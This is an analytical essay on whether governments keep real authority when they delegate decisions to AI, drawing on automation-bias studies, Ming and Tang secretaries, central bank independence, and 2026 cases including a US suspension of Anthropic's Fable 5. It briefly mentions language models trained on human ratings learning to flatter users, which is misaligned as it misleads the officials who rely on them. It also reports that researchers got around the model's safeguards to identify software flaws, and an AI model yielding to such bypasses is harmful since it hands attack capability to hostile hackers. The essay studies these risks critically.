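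The Israeli Supreme Court ruled in April that the tracking could continue only if parliament authorized it by law, which parliament did in July. In March 2021 the court restricted it to people who did not cooperate with human contact tracers. The decision seemed to have returned to people, but when the Omicron variant appeared that November, the government revived wider tracking by emergency regulation, then dropped it within days. As with the American agencies of the First World War, officials could easily restart a system they had already built.

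England's exam results came back under human control faster. The government cancelled the 2020 school-leaving exams, and the regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers proposed, lowering about 39% of them. Students protested, and on 17 August, four days after publishing the results, the government abandoned the model and let the teachers' grades stand. The errors were easy to see because every student knew what grade to expect, and the teachers' grades were already available as a replacement. A ministry would find it much harder to reverse course if it had dismissed the people who could do the work.

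China shut down its national travel-tracking app in December 2022, as it gave up its policy of eliminating COVID-19, and Britain closed its contact-tracing app in April 2023. Both governments had lost their main reason to run the apps, so these closures show little about whether governments give up systems that remain useful after a crisis.

China's local health codes also show that human control does not guarantee good decisions. A red code on a person's phone restricted their movement. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou overrode the automated system and gave red codes to more than 1,300 people who had money in failing rural banks, to stop them from protesting. The authorities later punished five officials.

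In Israel, a court that heard cases during the emergency could force a change, and in England the press and electorate could, because ministers feared them. Emergency powers tend to weaken these institutions first. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's government avoided them altogether by having the president issue so many orders that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree. If a government automates decisions under such orders, there is no formal emergency whose expiry could prompt a review.

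### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government used exceptional power to take AI away rather than to expand its use. On 9 June Anthropic had released its newest model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws.

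The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government did this under export-control law without declaring an emergency, so the checks that many constitutions place on emergencies, such as a public declaration and a vote in parliament, did not apply. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law unprecedented. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had previously advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. One of Anthropic's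 customers sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that the government did not publish the order or its reasons, and that this is usual for letters of this type.

Defense One reports that the order also cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, although the agency may have kept earlier versions. It relays an official's account that the agency's test attackers, who look for weaknesses before real enemies do, lost access to Mythos. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among companies that wanted the models for defence.

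On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access on 1 July.

The government's earlier attempt to stop using Anthropic's systems had also weakened quickly. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out, according to Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*. By 19 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) was reporting that the NSA was using the company's most powerful model and that the military was broadening its use of Anthropic's tools. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* cites a *New York Times* report that the White House chief of staff had approved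 the arrangement. The NSA reportedly lacked enough new chips to run competing models on its classified networks, while Anthropic's ran on older chips.

The June order is good evidence that a state can cut off an AI model within hours if the model runs on a company's computers and the company obeys, but it is weak evidence that a state can do without capable AI. Few offices could have come to depend on the models, which were three days old, and agencies could still use older or competing systems. The government also withdrew the models because it feared that hackers would use them, not because officials were deferring to them too much.

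The 18 days also don't show how long the government could have held out. It may have relented because the harm from losing the model was growing, but it also got much of what it wanted. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company built a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, and promised government testers earlier access to future models. The company also found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. If that is right, the order did little to keep the capability from hostile hackers, while American defenders lost their best tool. The February ban tells us more about dependence, because the agency needed a particular system for its work and got an exception within two months.

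### What the government kept afterwards

The government kept some of the power after the controls ended. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government, and stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received approval for a broad release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration reportedly completed its framework for such releases in early August but had still not published it in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it.

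Conner also wrote the article for the Center, a left-leaning advocacy group that opposes the administration, so these judgements are not independent. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion in June. A company that has watched the government shut off a competitor's product has a strong reason to agree to a "voluntary" request.

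This looks like Higgs's ratchet, although a few months are too short to show that the change will last. The change has also given human officials more say over which AI models the public can use. This power makes it easier for a government to withdraw a model that its own departments rely on too heavily. The Center points out that a government could also use the power to secretly let one political party use a new model before an election and deny it to the other. It wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions that are publicly disclosed and can be challenged in court, and possibly to give itself the power to overrule them.

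## Can officials keep the final say in law and lose it in practice?

Gradual delegation to AI can happen in an ordinary office in a quiet year, without the outside pressure from competition or emergencies that people usually notice. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. Using an assistant this way doesn't in itself transfer power, but it can lead to a transfer, depending on what a busy office does next.

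### From search tool to rubber stamp

An office that hears appeals from people denied disability benefits might buy a system to find the relevant pages in each two-hundred-page file. The official still reads and decides, but only from the pages the system selected. Niu (2026) explains in *The Chancellor Trap* that such software usually turns the question and every document into lists of numbers, measures how close each document is to the question, and passes on only the closest few. A doctor's letter that describes an illness in unusual words may fall just outside the selection, and the official would have no sign that it exists.

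The following year the system also drafts the decision. The official can rewrite the draft, but she now starts from a finished argument. Then a manager who wants to clear the backlog makes the draft the default, so approving it takes one click but rejecting it requires a written justification. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman et al., 2025) tested something similar in an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions.

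After a few years of this, the officials may be worse at doing the work unaided. The best evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help spot precancerous growths. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The study was not randomised, so the patients may have differed, but the drop appeared within months and among people who had done the work for years. A recruit who joins the benefits office after the system arrives may never learn to write a decision.

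Overriding the system also becomes risky for a career. Niu points out that an official who overrides it and gets the case wrong takes the full blame, whereas one who follows it can blame the system. Suppose the decision is yes-or-no and the official thinks that the draft is wrong with probability q. Let V be the blame she would suffer for a mistaken override, and F the blame for signing a mistaken draft. Overriding exposes her to expected blame of (1 − q)V, and signing exposes her to qF. She protects herself by overriding only if

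q > V/(V + F).

If an official faces the same penalty for overriding a correct draft as for signing a wrong one, she will override when she is more than 50% sure that the draft is wrong, which is also the point at which overriding starts to improve accuracy. If the penalty for a mistaken override is four times as large, the threshold rises to 80%, so she will sign a draft that she is 70% sure is wrong. A scandal can reverse this bias. When newspapers are looking for officials who obeyed a faulty algorithm, the penalty for signing a wrong draft (F) may exceed the penalty for a mistaken override (V), and she will then override drafts that are probably right.

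Approval quickly became routine in Polish job centres. From 2014 they used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, found that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. The reported reasons were that clerks lacked time, feared trouble with their supervisors and believed the algorithm was objective, so the low rate is weak evidence that the algorithm worked well.

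Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that this kind of process ends in a trap, because once people's capacity to make decisions falls below a threshold, rebuilding it costs more than any institution will pay. In Sahoo's simulation this takes 15 to 20 years without safeguards and 25 to 35 years with them. Those figures come from the model's assumptions, not from data on any real government. Poland's government, however, scrapped its system in 2019, a year after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for the sorting, while the job centres still had clerks who could interview people themselves. The trap is more plausible for an office that has dismissed its staff.

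### Emperors and their secretaries

Niu argues that rulers have lost effective authority this way before. China's emperors had an unquestioned right to decide, but they depended on others to read, sort and answer their documents.

The Ming dynasty offers the closest parallel. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the office of chief minister so that he could control the government himself. Historians often cite a count from 1384, when 1,660 documents raising 3,391 matters reached him in eight days. That is more than 420 matters a day, or about two minutes for each if he worked for fourteen hours. Later emperors relied on a Grand Secretariat, whose members read each document and attached a slip of paper with a proposed reply. The emperor approved the draft in red ink or wrote a different reply. He could approve a draft with a stroke of the brush but had to work through the case again to reject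 it. Niu quotes the dynasty's official history, which records that the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

After a rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors used palace eunuchs as messengers because the regular bureaucracy was too slow at sending military orders. Over time the eunuchs gained the power to move some reports forward and hold others back. If a report of famine arrived after the emperor had approved a military campaign, it could not affect his decision. Niu compares the eunuchs to the software that decides which documents an official sees.

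Niu's oldest case is from the Qin dynasty in 207 BC, when the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials what it was. Some agreed with the chancellor, some kept quiet, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had the last group prosecuted. Niu likens this to training language models on human ratings, which can teach the models to agree with users even when the users are wrong.

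The Qin comparison is the weakest because Zhao Gao frightened officials into lying to their ruler, which is different from a chatbot flattering a minister. A government protects frightened officials by punishing whoever threatens them, while a minister can reduce flattery by asking her question without revealing which answer she prefers.

The Ming and Tang comparisons hold up better, but Niu says little about the rulers who took authority back. Zhang Juzheng, the most powerful of the Ming secretaries, ran the government for ten years while the Wanli Emperor was young. After Zhang died in 1582, the emperor stripped him of his honours and confiscated his family's property. In the early eighteenth century, under the next dynasty, the Kangxi and Yongzheng emperors told selected officials to write to them directly and in secret, so they could compare the bureaucracy's reports with those from people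 it did not control. Niu chose three dynasties because each illustrates a different bottleneck, which is a reasonable way to explain a mechanism but doesn't show how often rulers lost authority through it.

Officials can test an AI system more thoroughly than an emperor could test his secretaries, but they may get fewer independent warnings. Secretaries had personal motives, such as promoting relatives and ruining rivals, and nobody could rerun their reasoning. An auditor can give an AI system the same file a hundred times, changing one fact each time, and see which changes affect the draft. But secretaries also denounced one another, which gave an emperor some warning. If every ministry buys the same model, a minister who asks another department for a second opinion may get the same advice.

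Niu also looks for the pattern in modern data from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. He compares a United Nations index of how far each government has put its services online, which runs from 0 to 1, with whether any AI failure in that country appeared in the AI Incident Database a year later. The database is a public collection based largely on news reports. A rise of 0.1 in the index went with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded failure. Niu interprets this to mean that a highly digital administration can absorb its failures before the public hears of them.

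The estimate just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. A second method meets it, but with data from only six countries. Niu concedes that the figures don't show whether a government hides failures or has fewer of them. They also don't record who made any decision, so they are evidence about whether the public would find out if officials lost authority, not about whether officials have lost it. The Dutch and Australian benefits scandals are better evidence on that point, because both countries had advanced digital services but took years to recognise what their systems were doing.

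### How far people defer

Some experiments find that people follow machines against their better judgement, as one would expect if officials drift into approving whatever a system proposes. But the results are more mixed than the term "automation bias" suggests.

Michael Horowitz, who led the previous update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and Lauren Kahn ran one of the largest tests of whether people rely too much on AI advice. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), they recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among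 those who knew most. The participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake, but an official with half a day of AI training probably belongs in the middle group, which was the most prone to over-reliance.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that came closer to real government work. Participants decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew, after seeing a prediction of how each teacher would perform. Some were given an algorithm's prediction and others a human expert's, and other information in the file gave them reason to doubt it. The 605 participants in the first experiment and the 904 in the second followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. But they followed negative predictions from either source more often when the teacher belonged to an ethnic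 minority. People who seem to be deferring to a machine may therefore be accepting advice that suits their prejudices.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither extra deference to the algorithm nor selective use of its advice. The government had just fallen over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's algorithm had helped to ruin thousands of families, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that this had made the officials more alert. If they are right, a scandal can make officials more careful, though one experiment cannot show for how long.

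Officials sometimes ignore algorithms. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that the law led to only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave child-protection staff some wrong risk scores. Nobody had told the staff about the fault, but they also had other information about each family and used it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

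These cases are evidence that approval does not always become automatic, and they suggest when it does. The Kentucky judges had high status and no supervisor who could punish them for departing from a score. The Pennsylvania staff could check the score against records and the details of the call. The Polish clerks had little time and worried about their supervisors. A minister has status but often lacks time and independent information, so she could have less authority in practice than a child-protection worker.

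The systems in these studies mostly produced scores, whereas language models produce reasons. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi and colleagues gave six cases with ChatGPT recommendations to 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who received only sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the first group still scored about 62% on the flawed ones. The doctors followed bad advice often enough that it could have harmed patients, but they did not follow it blindly.

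Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles that tend to prompt a quick wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. They used it on more than half of the puzzles. Compared with people who had no assistant, their accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when it was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not remove the effect, and most officials get neither that kind of payment nor that kind of feedback.

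A system that is right 95% of the time would still make Shaw and Nave's participants much more accurate overall, so relying on it would be sensible. But their accuracy would then depend on the system's, and a human veto gives no protection if people accept the system's wrong answers.

### A reviewer as an alibi

Governments usually respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to review the decisions. Green (2022) examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some forbid decisions made solely by a machine. Others require that officials be free to depart from the machine's output, or that their involvement be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

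Green's more serious objection is that the requirement can do harm by letting an agency adopt a system it should not use at all, because the agency can answer critics by pointing to the reviewer. When the system fails, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In the Dutch scandal, as Niu describes it, the algorithm used signs such as dual nationality to label parents as likely fraudsters. Officials were entitled to review each file, but in practice the label was almost impossible to overcome.

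Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to show that a decision is suitable for an algorithm before adopting one, and produce evidence that people can supervise it in the way proposed. The public or its representatives would then have to approve. The Polish system would probably have failed the supervision requirement, because a short trial would have shown that clerks almost never changed a result.

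The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights accepts part of this criticism in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's conclusion that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The reviewer must be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, chief scientific adviser to a UK government department, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

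The official in the benefits office would probably fail the Committee's test, because she reads the system's selection and draft before she has any view of her own. The office could ask her to record a provisional decision first, but that would use up most of the time the system was meant to save. The test also protects her effective authority more than it protects the people whose appeals she hears. In the clinical studies described earlier, doctors formed their own opinion first, but where the AI was better than they were, most of their overrides were still wrong. The test therefore answers only half of Green's criticism, because someone can pass it and still make decisions worse.

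Niu proposes measures to help with the other half. The system would log the documents it found but left out, so an auditor could discover the doctor's letter. Each important draft would come with a written case against it, and anyone who rejected that case would have to record why. High-stakes approvals would include a compulsory delay. Niu doubts that organisations under competitive pressure will add these obstacles by choice, and expects regulation and public procurement rules to require them.

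British policy has moved both toward and away from human review. The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, asks for reviewers with appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence in its guidance *Human review*. But according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, UK law has allowed many fully automated decisions with safeguards since 5 February 2026, where it previously prohibited them with narrow exceptions. The government had two months to answer the Committee, and the campaign group Privacy International reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed with no commitments.

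### AI at the cabinet table

The best-known national cases involve AI systems with official titles, but a title is weak evidence of who decides. A more useful test is whether anyone in the government could still do the system's work if someone switched it off tomorrow.

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in giving AI a formal place in government. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026. Al Amir (2026) reports in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* that the cabinet approved a Cabinet AI Adviser System of 32 specialised assistants on 2 September. The assistants are to assess the likely effects of policies and laws, compare them with practice abroad, make recommendations, and check whether decisions are carried out.

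On the five-step scale, this system supplies facts and recommends options, and the law still leaves the decision to the ministers. Its follow-up role is less familiar. The system will check on officials as well as advise them, so a minister who rejects its advice may later find it reporting on the results. Sheikh Mohammed said that the goal was "faster and more accurate decisions". At the same meeting, the cabinet reviewed results that included 308 million digital transactions and 92% customer satisfaction with priority services. Those figures measure use and satisfaction but don't show whether policy has improved.

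AI has spread to other parts of the Emirati government since then. On 17 September the crown prince of Abu Dhabi chaired a meeting of the emirate's Executive Council, the first in which it used a platform of AI agents. According to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026), AI tools shaped the discussion of major public programmes, and the crown prince approved an expansion of the emirate's Liveability Strategy and a nurseries project. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) reported on 25 November that the federal government had introduced its own AI platform.

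A crown prince who approves a plan after a discussion shaped by AI might have changed half of it or none of it. The Emirates have no elected government that voters can remove and no opposition party that could demand the drafts, so outsiders would probably be among the last to know if ministers were losing effective authority. The rulers have good reason to watch for this, as the emperors did, but their interest is in keeping personal control rather than in being accountable to the public.

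Albania's case looks more dramatic but involves a smaller change. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a virtual assistant from the government's online services portal, as a minister who would make public tenders free of corruption. If Diella had awarded contracts by itself, Albania would have moved to the last step of the scale, where AI acts alone. But the presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so the legal authority stayed with a human politician.

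There is little sign that practical authority moved to Diella either. 24 ore's *Më pak burokraci* describes Diella presenting a new model of centralised procurement in a video message, which is a spokesperson's job. When Rama spoke at a peace forum in Paris, the government was still aiming for procurement run entirely by AI, according to 24 ore's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. If someone switched Diella off, officials would presumably go on awarding contracts.

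Diella may illustrate the opposite of the Chancellor Trap. In December 2025 a court ordered house arrest for the head of the state agency that built it, as part of an investigation into rigged tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, alleges that the virtual minister was a smokescreen for embezzlement. This is not a court's finding, but people could plausibly keep effective authority and use a machine's reputation for impartiality to avoid blame. Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania’s AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape the country's decisions. For tenders, the same people as before are most likely still in charge.

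Leaders have drawn similar criticism just for consulting chatbots. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI at Umeå University, replied, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." Earlier that year *New Scientist* used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts to appear on.

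This use belongs at the bottom of the scale because both men had civil servants to advise them, and a leader who asks for a second opinion has already heard a first. It could move up if a leader started asking the chatbot before the civil servants, or instead of them. The public would find that hard to detect, since it learned of Kyle's questions only because a journalist requested them.

AI has probably influenced the content of law more in places that gave it no official title. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to write a bill that would stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. He submitted the text without telling the other 35 councillors that ChatGPT had written it, and they passed it unanimously. Rosário chose the aim, so a person kept part of the effective authority, but the other councillors found out that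 they had enacted a machine's draft only because he announced it afterwards. The law was harmless, but a harmful one would have gone through the same procedure.

National governments are now considering the same method on a larger scale. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft federal regulations, and that its general counsel had told staff the rules only needed to be "good enough". AI would set the default for rules on matters such as aircraft and pipelines. The department must still publish most proposed rules for public comment, which gives outsiders a chance to find errors its staff missed, provided someone at the department reads the comments.

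## Have constitutional norms held when another decision-maker promised better results?

Long before AI, elected politicians handed decisions to people who promised better results. Those people were human, so these cases tested a related norm, that voters should be able to remove whoever decides. They are still good evidence of how readily governments give up decisions to get better results, and of which powers they keep when they do.

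### Why politicians gave up interest rates

The short-term interest rate affects prices and jobs across a whole economy. In many countries a finance minister used to set it or could overrule the central bank. Britain's Chancellor set it until May 1997. In most rich democracies an independent committee at the central bank now sets the rate, and voters cannot remove its members.

The economists who argued for this change did not mainly claim that central bankers knew more. They argued that politicians cannot keep a promise about inflation. In a simplified textbook version of the problem, a government would like zero inflation and output k points above normal. Output rises above normal only if inflation, p, is higher than the rate x that people expected when they agreed wages, or if the economy has a lucky shock, s. Output is therefore p − x + s above normal. If a is the weight that the government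 gives to inflation relative to output, it chooses p to make

ap² + (p − x + s − k)²

as small as possible, and its best choice is p = (x + k − s)/(1 + a). But people can work this out too, and they set x to match. Average inflation is then k/a, and average output is no higher than normal.

If k is 4 and a is 1, the country has 4% inflation and gains nothing from it. Nobody would believe a government that promised zero inflation, because once workers and firms had agreed wages, it would do better by breaking the promise. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. If the banker's a is 4, average inflation falls to 1%. But the banker also does less to cushion the economy, so the share of a shock that reaches output, a/(1 + a), rises from a half to four-fifths. Rogoff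 therefore concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight.

Early evidence suggested that countries could give up political control of their central banks and get lower inflation without hurting growth or employment. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries and found higher and more variable inflation where politicians controlled the central bank, but little sign that political control affected growth or unemployment.

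The argument for independent central banks applies only partly to AI. An independent central bank is useful because politicians cannot overrule it. If they could, people would again expect them to break their promise to keep inflation low. Most of the case for AI advice is that it is more accurate, and a minister can follow an accurate flood forecast while keeping the right to reject it. The central bank argument applies better where politicians have a motive to decide badly, such as a wish to steer contracts to friends. Albania's prime minister made this argument for the virtual minister Diella.

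### A reform that spread faster than its evidence

Central bank independence spread across much of the world in about a decade. The political scientist Johnson writes that by the mid-1990s every post-communist government had passed a law giving its central bank significant independence.

The evidence was weaker than the speed of the change suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* objects that studies linking independence to low inflation may have found only the immediate cause, since a country that already wants stable prices is more likely to protect its central bank. It also questions how researchers turned legal wording into numerical scores and why they mixed periods of fixed and floating exchange rates.

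Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, found that the effect of central bank reform on inflation depended on how tightly a country already constrained its leaders. Inflation fell after reform mainly in countries with intermediate constraints. It was usually already low in countries with strong constraints, such as Britain, while leaders in countries with weak constraints could often ignore the reform. Zimbabwe, for example, gave its central bank more autonomy in 1995, but this did little to restrain Robert Mugabe's government. The results are correlations, and the difference between countries with intermediate and weak constraints was usually not statistically significant.

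Acemoglu and colleagues also describe a "seesaw effect", in which politicians who lose one tool use another instead. Colombia made its central bank independent in 1991. A few years later, President Ernesto Samper faced impeachment over drug money in his campaign. He could not print money to win support, but public employees received large pay rises. A government that let an AI system decide benefit claims impartially might find other ways to favour its supporters, such as changing who qualifies.

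If the proof was weak, something else must explain why so many governments made their central banks independent at about the same time. McNamara (2002), in *Rational Fictions*, argues that they copied a model that had come to look modern and responsible, because it gave them legitimacy in uncertain times. Her account fits the countries where inflation was already low, although Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that those governments wanted to prevent a return to the inflation of the 1970s. If McNamara is even partly right, governments could hand decisions to AI because governments they admire have done so, even if AI has not visibly outperformed people.

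### What elected bodies kept

Politicians gave up the monthly decision on interest rates but kept a good deal of power over the central bankers who make it. They usually set the goal the bank must pursue. New Zealand's parliament made stable prices the central bank's main goal in 1989, added employment in 2018 and removed it again in 2023. Politicians also choose the bank's leaders, and in most countries they can end its independence with an ordinary law. The euro area is the main exception, because changing the European Central Bank's status requires every member state to agree to amend a treaty. In Britain, the Treasury can also direct monetary policy in "extreme economic circumstances", though the order lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it.

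A legal mandate constrains an agency less than it appears to. American law requires the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to pursue stable prices and maximum employment, but the Fed itself decided in 2012 that stable prices meant 2% inflation. *Central Banks* observes that central bankers routinely present their choices as dictated by their legal mandate. An agency that relied on AI could describe its decisions the same way, which would obscure just as much discretion.

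Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may legitimately give an independent body this much freedom. The goal should be one that the legislature can specify and that politicians have real trouble committing themselves to. Society's preferences about it should be fairly stable, and experts should have good reason to expect the policy tools to work. The body should not make major choices about who gains and who loses, or about society's values, and it should explain itself in public to a legislature that can oversee it.

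By Tucker's test, governments should delegate fewer decisions to AI than its accuracy might suggest. Deciding which patients to move before a flood involves a choice about values, and there is usually no promise that politicians would break if they kept the decision. Sorting tax returns for audit fits the test better, since the goal is clear and politicians might be tempted to spare their friends. But Tucker's conditions describe when delegation is legitimate, and governments can delegate without meeting them. After 2008, central banks bought large amounts of government debt, which raised the value of what wealthier people owned, and most kept their independence.

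Politicians who keep power over appointments can use it to regain control of a decision, even when independent officials would decide better. In Turkey, President Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021 and pressed for lower interest rates. Official inflation passed 80% in 2022.

### Trump's attempt to remove Lisa Cook

The Federal Reserve has faced a similar threat since 2025. President Trump has repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, and on 25 August 2025 he tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors, over an allegation of mortgage fraud that she denies. According to AP's *What the Supreme Court’s ruling in the Cook case means* (2026), her removal would let him appoint someone more amenable.

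Federal law lets a president remove a Federal Reserve governor only "for cause". On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this protection is constitutional and that Cook could stay in office while her case continues, because Trump had not given her proper notice and a chance to answer the charge. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the Fed is a narrow exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court struck down similar protection for the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, and it now treats removal at will as the general rule for senior executive officers. The majority upheld the Fed's protection because it saw the Fed as a successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had also shielded from politics.

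The ruling has protected Cook only for now, because the president can try again with a fairer procedure. PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that Trump set up a committee of inquiry on 9 October. According to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), its three members all hold or have been chosen for posts in his administration, and on 17 November Cook's lawyer called it a façade for a decision already made. No court has yet decided whether the allegation would count as cause for removal. Meanwhile, Trump gained a new Fed chair, Kevin Warsh, through the ordinary appointment process. Scripps News' *Warsh faces first big test as Fed chair with markets watching closely* (2026) describes Warsh's first policy meeting in June, amid high inflation.

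*Slaughter* probably also limits how far the United States could insulate an AI system from presidential control. If presidents must be able to dismiss senior officials at will, a court would be unlikely to accept an AI agency that no president could overrule, and there is no precedent for one in early American history. This problem would not arise if presidents could switch the system off, even if they never did.

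### Experts in office during the euro crisis

In November 2011 Italy and Greece went further and put unelected experts in charge of the whole government. Investors were demanding more than 7% a year to lend to Italy for ten years when Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi resigned. Mario Monti, an economist and former European commissioner, succeeded him and formed a cabinet with no party politicians. In Greece Lucas Papademos, a former vice-president of the European Central Bank, led a coalition in which most ministers still came from the parties.

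Monti and Papademos both needed the support of elected members of parliament to govern. Monti won his first confidence vote in the lower house by 556 to 61, and Papademos won his by 255 to 38. Papademos left office after six months, following an election. Monti announced his resignation in December 2012, after Berlusconi's party withdrew its support. He then led an alliance into the election, and it won about a tenth of the vote.

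The parliaments thus gave experts authority and took it back within 18 months. Members of parliament kept the formal authority to remove an expert, but they had less control in practice over the policies any successor could pursue. The European Central Bank had written to Berlusconi in August 2011 with a list of reforms it expected, and Greece needed loans from creditors who set conditions.

### A power that moved while the text stayed the same

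The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and nobody has amended that clause. Congress last declared war in June 1942. In 1950 President Truman sent troops to Korea without asking Congress to authorise the war. Some later presidents obtained a resolution short of a declaration, as George W. Bush did for Iraq, but Bill Clinton bombed Serbia in 1999 and Barack Obama bombed Libya in 2011 without such a resolution.

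The argument for letting presidents decide resembles the argument for letting AI decide. A president can act faster than 535 legislators, see more of the intelligence and keep a secret.

Congress did try to recover its power. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress approves them. When the Libyan operation passed 60 days, Obama's administration argued that the bombing did not amount to "hostilities". Members of Congress had sued over Serbia, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that they had no standing. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has in practice needed to pass a law to stop a war, and the president can veto that law. A president who wants to continue a war therefore needs the support of just over a third of one chamber.

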